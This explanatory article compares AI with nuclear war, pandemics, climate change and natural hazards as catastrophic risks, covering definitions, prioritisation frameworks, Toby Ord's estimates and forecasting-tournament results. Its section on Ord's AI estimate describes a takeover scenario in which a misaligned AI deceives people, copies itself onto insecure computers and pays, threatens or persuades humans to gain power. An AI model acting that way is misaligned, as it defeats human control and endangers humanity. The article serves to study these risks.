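# How AI is ranked against other catastrophic risks

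## What it means to rank catastrophic risks

Since the early 2000s, researchers, forecasters, governments and charitable funders have compared *hazards*, the sources of possible catastrophe for humanity as a whole: nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions and artificial intelligence (AI). They compare them because money and attention are scarce. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) warned that people who study hazards one at a time can fixate on the one or two that are getting attention at the time, and can miss cases in which a precaution against one hazard creates another.

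The AI scenarios in these comparisons usually involve very capable systems. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual tasks at least as well as people, and *superintelligence* is AI well beyond human ability. In some scenarios, the AI is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. In others, people use AI to do harm on purpose. AI's place in a ranking depends partly on facts about the technology, and partly on what the author counts as a catastrophe and what the ranking measures.

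### Existential and global catastrophic risk

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly), and reserved the term for risks that are both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would end intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) widened the scope to include all or almost all future generations.

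Extinction is only one way to meet this definition. A collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recovered would also meet it, as would a permanent, repressive world government, even if it killed few people. Some authors use "existential risk" more narrowly. The review *Extinction of the human species* (2025), for example, treats existential risk and extinction risk as interchangeable for its own purposes.

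A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of very serious harm on a global scale, including disasters from which humanity could recover. Bostrom and Cirkovic excluded disasters with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, included those with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and left everything in between undecided. Later authors set higher thresholds. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, traces one common threshold, the death of at least 10% of the world's population, to a 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation. In 2022, Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, to distinguish unprecedented catastrophes from those people have already lived through.

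These thresholds are very far apart. Sundaram and Mani put the death toll of Covid-19 at about 7 million, and higher estimates put it at perhaps 20 million, which is near the 2008 threshold. Reaching the 10% threshold today would take more than 800 million deaths. Even the 1918 influenza pandemic, at the highest estimate of 100 million deaths, killed only about 5.4% of the people then alive. Sundaram and Mani list the Black Death among the very few events that have passed 10%.

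The choice of definition can change which hazard ranks first. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe by the 10% standard but not by the 25% standard, and it would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovered. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be existential, and that humanity could eventually recover even from a conventional world war. Suppose an analyst thinks nuclear war is much more likely than an AI catastrophe, but expects humanity to recover from most nuclear wars and not from a takeover by misaligned AI. That analyst can consistently rank nuclear war first among global catastrophic risks and AI first among existential ones.

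Definitions also differ on whether global catastrophic risks include existential ones. Bostrom and Cirkovic treated existential risks as an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks. Sundaram and Mani describe the same nesting, but their working definition covers only disasters less severe than existential ones, with recovery still possible. If the threshold for a global catastrophe is based on deaths alone, a permanent dictatorship that killed few people would be existential without being a global catastrophe. Anyone comparing two published figures therefore has to check which threshold each uses and whether it counts existential risks as global catastrophic risks.

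### How likely, and how bad

The evidence for probability estimates varies widely between risks. For asteroids, researchers can count craters and survey the objects that pass near Earth; Bostrom's 2002 paper gives a rate of about one collision every 500,000 years with a body at least a kilometre across. Bostrom and Cirkovic saw no comparably rigorous way to estimate the probability of a biological terrorist attack within ten years or a global totalitarian regime within the century. Analysts of those hazards have to rely on analogy, plausibility and judgement. Bostrom and Cirkovic still argued against leaving such hazards out, because that would exclude many of the largest risks.

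If a scientific analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake is probably much higher. Most of the risk may then come from the chance that the analysis is wrong, as Bostrom pointed out in 2013.

The most probable hazard need not be the most harmful, and "most harmful" depends on the unit. Bostrom and Cirkovic report a striking case from the World Economic Forum, whose 2007 survey of business leaders, economists and academics rated risks over a ten-year period. Measured in money, the worst were a collapse in asset prices and a retreat from globalisation. Measured in deaths, the top three were pandemics, disease in the developing world, and war. (The editors also complained that the survey defined several of its risks too poorly for anyone to tell whether they had come true.)

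The largest disagreement about harm concerns people who do not yet exist. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the bigger difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the second would prevent all future human history.

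In a 2013 paper, Bostrom estimated that Earth has room for at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives of normal length if it stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. Cutting the chance of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>−8</sup>) would then be worth a hundred million (10<sup>8</sup>) lives in expectation. The calculation assumes that the value of lives simply adds up, regardless of when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. Someone who counts only people now alive would see little difference between Parfit's two wars, and would have much less reason to treat existential risk as a separate category.

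Bostrom drew a rule called *maxipok* from this argument, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule first appears in the 2002 paper. Bostrom presented it as a rule of thumb for setting priorities when acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and accepted that other moral aims exist. Maxipok differs from the better-known rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can remove every existential risk, so the worst case is always an existential catastrophe, and people following the worst-case rule would enjoy the present as if extinction were imminent.

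Maxipok compares hazards using a common unit, the change an action makes to the probability of existential catastrophe. It does not by itself determine which hazard ranks highest. A hazard that nobody can influence is left out of the comparison, however likely it is.

### Where the next dollar does most good

Spending is a poor guide to how much a hazard deserves. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar who contributed to the 2008 book, suggested a rough check on budgets. A government that spends $1 million a year against a disaster that would cost $1 billion is acting as if the annual chance were about one in a thousand. If that estimate seems too low, the government may be spending too little. Bostrom and Cirkovic cautioned that if $1 million already buys every possible precaution, there is no reason to spend more, even if the disaster is far more likely. A careful analysis has to look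 at *marginal cost-effectiveness*, the good that the next dollar or hour would do.

The most widely used method for estimating it splits the question into scale, tractability and neglectedness. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving created the framework, and 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, developed it further. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the parts so that they multiply together:

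good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

*Scale* is how much better the world would be if the problem were solved. *Tractability*, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that doubling its resources would solve. *Neglectedness* is how little money and labour the problem receives now. It matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so returns diminish. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* assumes that returns are roughly logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort buys about the same amount of progress. Under that assumption, doubling a $10 billion effort costs ten times as much as doubling a $1 billion effort, for the same proportional gain.

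An example with invented numbers shows how the larger risk can be the worse place for the next dollar.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe this century | 10% | 2% |
| Current spending per year | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Share of the risk removed by doubling that spending | 1% | 1% |
| Resulting fall in the chance of catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points | 0.02 percentage points |
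| Average fall per extra $100 million a year | 0.001 percentage points | 0.02 percentage points |

Hazard A is five times as likely as Hazard B and would do the same harm, yet extra money does twenty times as much good against Hazard B. The result depends on the third row. If doubling the budget for Hazard B removed only 0.05% of the risk, extra money would do equal good against either hazard. The advantage would also shrink as funders spent more on Hazard B. With logarithmic returns, it would last only until Hazard B's budget reached about $2 billion a year.

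80,000 Hours would not put much trust in a twentyfold gap. It scores each factor on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten, so a twentyfold gap is about 2.6 points, and it treats a difference of three points or less as a close call. It also doubts the gaps of 10,000 times or more that the method sometimes produces, because a very high score may contain an error. Tractability is usually the hardest factor to score, because it requires forecasting what new work would achieve. Rankings also depend on how broadly a problem is defined. "Malaria" looks more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an unusually promising part of it, and an advocate could raise a favoured hazard's ranking by defining it narrowly.

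### One hazard at a time, or many at once

Money for reducing catastrophic risk can go to two kinds of work. *Threat-specific preparation* aims to prevent or limit one specific hazard, as when astronomers map asteroids that might hit Earth. Work on *general resilience* builds the capacity to absorb, adapt to and recover from many kinds of catastrophe.

The idea behind general resilience is that different hazards can do damage in the same way. Large asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war would all throw soot or fine particles into the atmosphere and alter the climate. Sundaram and Mani describe a framework by Shahar Avin and colleagues that breaks a catastrophe into a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit it. In their asteroid example, nobody has the technology to stop the impact, dust spreads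 over a large area, and food production fails because the dust blocks the light. Better asteroid defence would address the first of these problems, while a food supply that could survive without normal sunlight would address the last and also help after an eruption or a nuclear war.

Measures that protect against several hazards at once complicate any ranking of hazards by priority. A measure that gives a little protection against five hazards may be the best use of the money even if it isn't the top choice for any one of them. According to Sundaram and Mani, governance still mostly deals with one hazard at a time.

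### Why AI is hard to place

AI is hard to rank against other catastrophic risks, partly because no global AI catastrophe has ever happened. Analysts therefore have no past frequency to start from, as they do with asteroids, eruptions and pandemics. A misaligned superintelligence would be a hazard in its own right, but AI could also be a *risk factor*, something that raises the chance or harm of other catastrophes. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes both a badly programmed superintelligence that destroys humanity and a small group that uses the first superintelligence to set up a repressive world government. An analyst has to decide whether to count the second case under AI or totalitarianism. Unlike an asteroid, AI could also lower other risks. The same paper argues for getting superintelligence early, because humanity will have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and its advice and inventions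 would help against the other risks. A full account would have to include both these reductions and the added danger, and the result could depend on the order in which technologies arrive.

### How AI entered the comparison

Early warnings about human extinction came largely from scientists worried about nuclear weapons, and later about environmental damage, biological weapons and other technologies. AI was already prominent in the general list Bostrom drew up in a 2002 paper. He ranked eleven routes to sudden extinction in rough order of probability and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living. Engineered pathogens came fifth and runaway global warming last. Bostrom offered the order as a basis for discussion and gave no separate probabilities, but he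 called any figure below 25% for existential disaster as a whole misguided.

The 2008 book has a chapter on AI, and its publisher's description lists general artificial intelligence among the gravest risks of the century, along with nuclear war, global warming and biological weapons. The field studying these risks was small but growing. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) describes considerable growth over two decades, and Sundaram and Mani find a steep rise in publications from about 2010.

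By 2016 AI had come first in at least one influential ranking, in which 80,000 Hours scored ten problem areas on scale, tractability and neglectedness to estimate where extra effort would do the most good. According to *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the scores made work on AI risk more than a thousand times as promising as work on health in developing countries, which came last. Readers could take a quiz to vary the assumptions. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord published probability estimates that also put AI first.

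## Toby Ord's estimates, which put AI first

*The Precipice* (2020) is Ord's book about the ways humanity could lose its future. In one table, Ord estimates the chance that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe in the following hundred years. He explained many of the figures in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). A researcher writing as MichaelA discussed the other rows in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020).

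| Hazard | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity, such as nanotechnology or a permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
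| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All risks together** | **1 in 6** |

The rows add up to about 19%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%, close to Ord's rounded total. AI makes up more than half of the sum, and Ord rates it a hundred times as likely to end humanity's prospects as either nuclear war or climate change.

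### What kind of probabilities these are

The figures are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly Ord believes each outcome will happen. He gives scientists' calculations, where they exist, in his discussion of each hazard. Astronomers, for example, put the chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across will hit Earth in an average century at about 1 in 1.5 million. Ord's estimates in the table also reflect his judgement about what such calculations leave out, such as whether people could deflect the asteroid or survive on stored food. He warns in the caption that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower".

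Ord dates a catastrophe to the point when humanity can no longer prevent it. If warming passed a point of no return this century, he would count the catastrophe in this century even if civilisation didn't collapse until a later one.

The total also assumes that people will act to reduce the risks. If humanity mostly kept ignoring them, Ord's estimate would be about 1 in 3. He expects near misses and visible advances in AI and biotechnology to prompt enough action to halve that. In the interview, he suggested that 1 in 3 might be the better headline figure, because a really serious effort could remove nearly all of the risk.

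### How Ord reaches 1 in 10 for AI

The AI estimate multiplies two probabilities:

chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century (50%) × chance that humanity then loses control of its future (20%) = 10%

Ord based the first number on his own knowledge of the field and on surveys. He told Wiblin and colleagues that a typical AI expert gave about a 50% chance of AGI smarter than humans this century, and that the public gave a similar answer. He thought anyone with a very different number would need to explain why.

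Ord's argument for the second number starts with an analogy. Humans control their own future in a way that orangutans do not, because humans are better at thinking, communicating and working together. An AI system that was even better at these things would remove the advantage that keeps people in charge. If the system were an agent pursuing its own goal, it would have reasons to deceive people and take power from them, since they might otherwise interfere. Ord added that the researchers trying to align AI with human values were finding the problem extremely difficult and were not very hopeful. He saw no good reason to put the chance of a safe outcome above 80%.

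A system without a body could still gain power through people. Ord pointed out that Hitler and Stalin each started as one person and came to control a large share of the world's military strength, mostly by influencing others. AI could copy itself onto millions of poorly secured computers, then pay, threaten or persuade people to act for it. A future in which humans survived only as something useful to the AI would still be an existential catastrophe, and Ord did not claim that AI would kill everyone. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* also singles out loss of control over AGI as the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction.

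Koehler asked in the interview, in effect, why anyone would build such a system if the danger was so great. Ord replied that the evidence would probably stay ambiguous. Some developers might put the chance of disaster at 50% and others at 2%, and those with the lowest estimates would be the most willing to go ahead, under economic or military pressure. He added that governments had built nuclear weapons despite the obvious danger.

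Ord's 20% estimate of the chance of losing control, given superhuman AI, has weaker support than his 50% estimate of the chance that such AI arrives this century. He thought a reasonable starting estimate of the chance of losing control could lie anywhere between 5% and 95%. If the 50% is held fixed, that range gives a total risk of between 2.5% and 47.5%. Someone who is sure that superhuman AI will arrive this century, and who accepts Ord's 20%, should put the total risk at 20%.

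Ord said that a critic who put the risk from AI at 2% would not be far from his own view and should respond to it in much the same way. At 2%, AI would rank below engineered pandemics in his table but would still be 20 times as large a risk as nuclear war. AI would also stay ahead of nuclear war within the margin of error given in the caption. If the AI figure were three times too high and the nuclear figure three times too low, the risk from AI would still be about 11 times as large.

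The scope of the AI row is also unclear. MichaelA noted that Ord mostly describes a system that seizes control, but also mentions a slow handover of power to AI and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems. If the 1 in 10 covers only the first scenario, Ord's full estimate for AI should be higher. Some of the risk from the other two may be counted in the 1 in 50 for other risks, which includes permanent dystopias.

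### Why nuclear war and climate change are so much lower

Ord breaks down nuclear war in the same way. He gives a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war within the century and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential, for a total risk of 1 in 1,000. Both percentages are a tenth of the corresponding ones for AI, so his estimate of the total risk from AI is a hundred times higher.

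The 2% is low because Ord expected survivors. The main known route from nuclear war to extinction is nuclear winter, in which soot high in the atmosphere darkens and cools the planet. Ord took this possibility seriously, but found that the scientists then working on it did not think it would kill everyone. New Zealand and south-eastern Australia could rely partly on fishing because they are coastal. New Zealand is also unlikely to be a major target, and Ord doubted that industrial society would end there. If civilisation did collapse everywhere, he thought recovery was plausible, since civilisation has arisen independently more than five times. But he acknowledged that estimates of the chance of recovery run from about 10% to 99.9%, with very little evidence to narrow the range.

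Ord's remaining concern about nuclear war is mostly that scientists have missed something. Nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone suggested they could cause a nuclear winter. A future arms race could also produce much larger arsenals than those of the Cold War.

Ord reached his estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change in a similar way. He had expected to show that it posed almost no existential risk, but found this harder than he thought. Burning all known fossil fuel reserves might warm the planet by 9 to 13°C. In the models he looked at, substantial areas stayed habitable at up to about 20°C of warming, and he knew of no mechanism that would plausibly cause extinction or permanent collapse. Most of his estimate comes from the possibility that an unprecedented change to the climate would do harm in a way nobody has modelled. He stressed that climate change could still cause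 enormous human suffering.

Humanity's survival so far is evidence that the extinction risk from natural hazards is low. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1% chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would be about two in a billion. Ord concludes that the natural risk is below 1 in 2,000 per century. The argument puts hardly any limit on risks from modern technology, because industrial society is only a couple of centuries old.

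Engineered pandemics rank second because someone could design one to kill as many people as possible. Natural pathogens evolve to spread, and they kill their hosts only to the extent that this helps them spread. Ord attributed more of the risk to small groups that want to kill everyone than to states, because biotechnology is becoming easier to use. A technique that only leading scientists can use may be within reach of students a year or so later.

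### From probability to priority

Ord uses the scale, tractability and neglectedness framework to decide which problems deserve more work. For existential risks, scale is the number of percentage points that a hazard adds to the total risk, and AI scores high on this measure. Climate change scores lower, and it also scores lower on neglectedness because so many people already work on it. Ord was glad that they did, but wanted extra effort to go to larger or more neglected risks. Within climate research, he wanted much more work on extreme warming, including on how it could threaten civilisation.

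Ord also estimates the size of risk factors, because a list of hazards can miss some of the best opportunities to reduce risk. He does this by asking how much the total risk would fall if each factor disappeared. He thinks it would fall by about a tenth if there were no chance of war between great powers this century, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. A tenth of his 1 in 6 total is about 1.7 percentage points, 17 times his figure for nuclear war as a direct cause of existential catastrophe. By this measure, someone working to reduce tension between the United States and China is addressing a far larger risk than someone working on asteroids.

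Ord roughly estimates that climate change, as a risk factor, contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, mostly by straining governments and international relations, which leaves less capacity to deal with other problems. He noted that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk think the indirect danger is much greater.

The size of a risk factor depends heavily on the AI estimate. Anything that makes an AI catastrophe a tenth more likely adds one percentage point if the AI risk is 10%, but only 0.2 points if it is 2%. Risk factors also overlap, so their contributions need not add up to the total. Ord worried that because almost any good cause lowers existential risk a little, people could use the idea of risk factors to justify what they already wanted to do, while the most neglected hazards got no extra help.

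*The Precipice* also gives reasons for prioritising risks that are soon, sudden and sharp. People in the future, who may know more, can work on distant risks, but only people alive today can deal with those that come soon. A sudden catastrophe leaves little time to react. With a sharp risk, smaller disasters are unlikely to come first as a warning. A takeover by misaligned AI could have all three features, whereas warming takes decades. But if an AI catastrophe would come without warning, there is less reason to expect the near misses that Ord thinks will help halve the total risk.

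Timing can also count against working on AI now. Ord accepted that an hour of research might do more good later, once it is clearer what form advanced AI will take. The value of surviving this century also depends on the danger in later ones. Ord expects a *time of perils*, in which risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that without such a fall, reducing risk need not be a high priority, even if the risk is high.

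### Two other rankings

A survey taken twelve years before Ord's book also ranked AI first, in a tie. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal poll of participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, who gave their best guesses of the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table shows the median answers.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
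|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

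AI's rank depends on the death toll. It is second from the bottom for a million deaths, below four other causes for a billion, and tied for first only for extinction. The median estimate for AI is 5% for both a billion deaths and extinction, which suggests that respondents thought an AI disaster that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone. Between the same two thresholds, the median falls from 10% to 1% for nuclear war and by a factor of 100 for natural pandemics. Like Ord, the respondents expected most other catastrophes to leave survivors.

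Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many people took part and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. People who attend a conference on global catastrophic risk are also likely to be more worried about it than most. Later surveys, including a large forecasting tournament, asked similar questions of a wider range of people.

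The 2008 survey's overall median of 19% is close to Ord's 1 in 6, although the survey asked only about extinction. The agreement is weak evidence that either figure is right, because Ord worked at the same Oxford institute as Sandberg and Bostrom and built on Bostrom's definition of existential risk. MichaelA warned in the discussion below his essay that similar estimates might only mean that people had anchored on one another's numbers.

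A more recent comparison by two economists has the same problem. In *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*, Noy and Uher (2022) reviewed solar flares, super-volcanic eruptions, severe pandemics and misaligned AI, and concluded that AI most likely posed the greatest global catastrophic and existential risk of the four. But they relied largely on Ord, the 2008 survey and another published comparison for the probability of an AI catastrophe, so their review adds an endorsement from outside the field but hardly any new evidence about that probability. They also described AI's 5% as the highest extinction estimate in the survey, although nanotechnology weapons had the same median.

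Researchers know much less about AI than about the other three hazards Noy and Uher ranked. For a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859, Noy and Uher cite estimates of frequency and of economic losses, some above $2 trillion. They found no specific estimates of the economic or social damage AI could cause, or of the costs and benefits of reducing the risk. They did not compare AI with nuclear war or climate change, so their ranking neither supports nor contradicts the largest gap in Ord's table.

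### What Ord changed in 2024

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk at an effective altruism conference, Ord reviewed how the four main hazards had changed since he wrote the book. He gave no new numbers. He said that he had rounded most of the original figures to the nearest factor of ten and that none had changed by that much.

Climate risk was down. Emissions were well below the worst of the standard scenarios, on which many of the direst predictions are based. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, from a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C to one of 2.5–4°C. Much of the existential risk had come from the chance of a figure above the likely range. Ord noted that lower emissions had reduced the danger, whereas the research showed that it had always been smaller than people feared. In the online discussion of *The Precipice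 Revisited*, a commenter who appears to be Ord was more cautious, mentioning a long run of record heat and suggesting that "mixed" might be a better summary.

Nuclear risk had risen, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war than anyone expected when Ord was writing. New START, the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia, was due to expire in February 2026 with no option to renew, and Ord thought that stockpiles would probably grow. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had pulled out. Larger arsenals would matter for the 2% in his calculation, because he had based that figure partly on the lack of any known way for existing weapons to cause extinction.

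Ord saw changes in both directions on pandemic risk. Covid-19 exposed weak institutions and did not lead to the surge in biodefence spending that many experts had expected. But several vaccines were ready within a year, when the previous record was ten years. Ord was also hopeful about cleaner indoor air and genetic sequencing that can detect unknown pathogens, both of which would help against natural and engineered diseases. However, risky research on pathogens was continuing much as before, and language models could make it easier for someone with bad intentions to cause a pandemic.

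Developments in AI were also mixed. When Ord wrote the book, the leading systems were agents that learned to win games but learned nothing about human values. By 2024 they were language models, which had learned a great deal about human values from text and were not inherently agents. Ord thought this gave developers a chance to build safe, non-agent systems first. But he also expected people to turn language models into powerful agents, and they have since done so, which makes the change less reassuring than it looked. Competition had become more dangerous because some of the world's largest companies had joined the race to build advanced AI. But governments had begun to take the risk seriously. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union had signed a declaration on AI safety, and Britain and the United States had set up safety institutes.

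### Are the numbers too precise?

Many critics object that such figures are guesses that look more exact than they are. MichaelA found even the factor-of-3 margin of error in Ord's caption surprisingly confident, and thought some estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or more. Others reject the exercise itself, as in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

Ord defended his use of numbers by telling Wiblin and colleagues that it would be almost irresponsible to write a whole book about these risks and describe them only as "serious" or "severe". A reader could not tell whether he meant one in a million, which can still justify a precaution such as wearing a seat belt, or something far higher. He kept his own estimates separate from the scientific ones and did not expect the evidence in the book to compel anyone to accept his own. Numbers also make it easier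 to find the source of a disagreement, since a critic of the AI figure can reject the 50%, the 20% or both.

This is a good reason to publish the estimates, but it does not make them accurate. People disagree more deeply about what to believe when there is little evidence. Koehler noticed that the least familiar hazards had the highest numbers in Ord's table, and asked whether their novelty was the reason. Ord agreed that the two were strongly connected. A long record can show that a hazard is rare, and AI has no such record. But Ord rejected the view that we should give a radical possibility a tiny probability until someone proves otherwise. That rule may help scientists avoid false discoveries, he argued, but someone deciding what to believe should aim to be realistic, and cannot simply assume that humans would stay in charge of something more intelligent than themselves.

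Wiblin and Koehler saw a danger in this reasoning, because if ignorance raises the estimate, people should worry most about whatever they understand least. Ord replied that AI was different because there were specific arguments for concern, which were the analogy with human dominance and the reasons an AI agent would seek power. He said he would be much less worried without them. His AI figure therefore depends on how strong those arguments are. The reviewer of *The Precipice* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out that a more sceptical approach to unprecedented events could lower Ord's estimate of total risk from 1 in 6 to 1 in 1,000.

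In a ranking of many uncertain estimates like this one, the highest is more likely than the others to be an overestimate, because upward errors help put it at the top. Ord said that the large, uncertain figures could change the most with a small amount of new evidence.

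## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and other surveys of opinion

Ord's table gives one person's judgement of every hazard. Ezra Karger, an economist, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, wanted to know whether other people would give similar numbers. Karger recalled in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that they found only scattered estimates and a survey that conference attendees had filled in quickly. Their research group, the Forecasting Research Institute, therefore ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022.

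### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants. Eighty-nine were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts in earlier tournaments. The other 80 were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, existential risk in general or other relevant subjects. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives the two numbers the other way round, but the tables in the same post show 88 superforecasters answering.)

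Matt Clancy describes the tournament's four-stage process in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them online in groups of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated again and submitted new forecasts. Each team also wrote a summary of its main arguments.

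Forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so the organisers couldn't reward participants for getting them right. They gave prizes for good written arguments and rewarded accuracy on nearer events. For forecasts beyond 2030 they used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predict what the superforecasters and the experts will say, and score better the closer they come. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who do well at this also make accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether the link holds over decades.

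In the tournament, a *catastrophe* meant that more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period died by the end of it. *Extinction* included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the Black Death killed about 20% of humanity but might not count as a catastrophe under the five-year limit, because it took decades. The tournament's definition of extinction is narrower than Ord's definition of existential catastrophe because it leaves out permanent dictatorships and any collapse with more than 5,000 survivors.

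### What the two groups forecast

The table shows the median forecasts for the period up to 2100. The AI figures come from Hadshar, and the nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* The pathogen figures come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

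| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Other natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts, ranked far below AI and nuclear weapons. Superforecasters gave them a 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.0043% chance of causing extinction. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.09%, according to the blog post *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023).

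The tournament does not show where climate change ranks. Participants forecast global temperatures and the progress of clean technology, but AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens were the only human-made hazards for which they estimated the chance of catastrophe or extinction.

The experts in each row are specialists in that hazard, so comparing expert figures across rows means comparing different groups of people. About 30 AI experts answered the AI questions and 13 nuclear experts answered the nuclear ones. The pathogen figures come from the final survey, which only seven biological-risk experts completed. The Institute's funders worried that open debate about deadly pathogens might help someone plan an attack, so participants answered those questions privately, before and after the tournament. The table's expert estimates of extinction risk are higher for engineered pathogens than for nuclear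 weapons, but when Williams treats all the experts as a single group, biological risk ranks below both AI and nuclear weapons.

The totals come from a separate question, and the medians for individual hazards need not add up to the median total. The experts' figures for catastrophe from each hazard add up to about 24%, more than their 20% total. The superforecasters' figures for extinction from each named hazard add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% total. The difference could include hazards that nobody asked about. The totals are easy to confuse with the AI figures. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris from memory that AI experts had put the risk of extinction by AI at 6% and superforecasters had put it at 1%, but those are the figures for extinction from all causes.

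### Why AI ranks higher for extinction than for catastrophe

Superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Experts ranked AI first on both measures, with a much larger lead for extinction.

The order changes because the participants expected people to survive a nuclear war. Dividing each extinction figure by the matching catastrophe figure gives a rough idea of how often they thought a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. For superforecasters, the result is about 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear weapons and 0.2% for natural pathogens. For experts, it is 25% for AI, 7% for nuclear weapons and 1% for natural pathogens. These differences are large, though a ratio of two medians may not match any one person's view.

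The forecasters' written arguments support this reading. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live on isolated islands or in the Arctic. They disagreed about nuclear winter. Some thought that even a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that a global war would. *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that AI's figure is higher because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

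Sceptics in the tournament responded that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that people would fight back, and that an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of reaching millions of people in remote places. Others replied that an AI would not need to look for them, because it might use up resources that people need to live or make the environment uninhabitable. Hadshar also records the argument that an AI might need to succeed only once.

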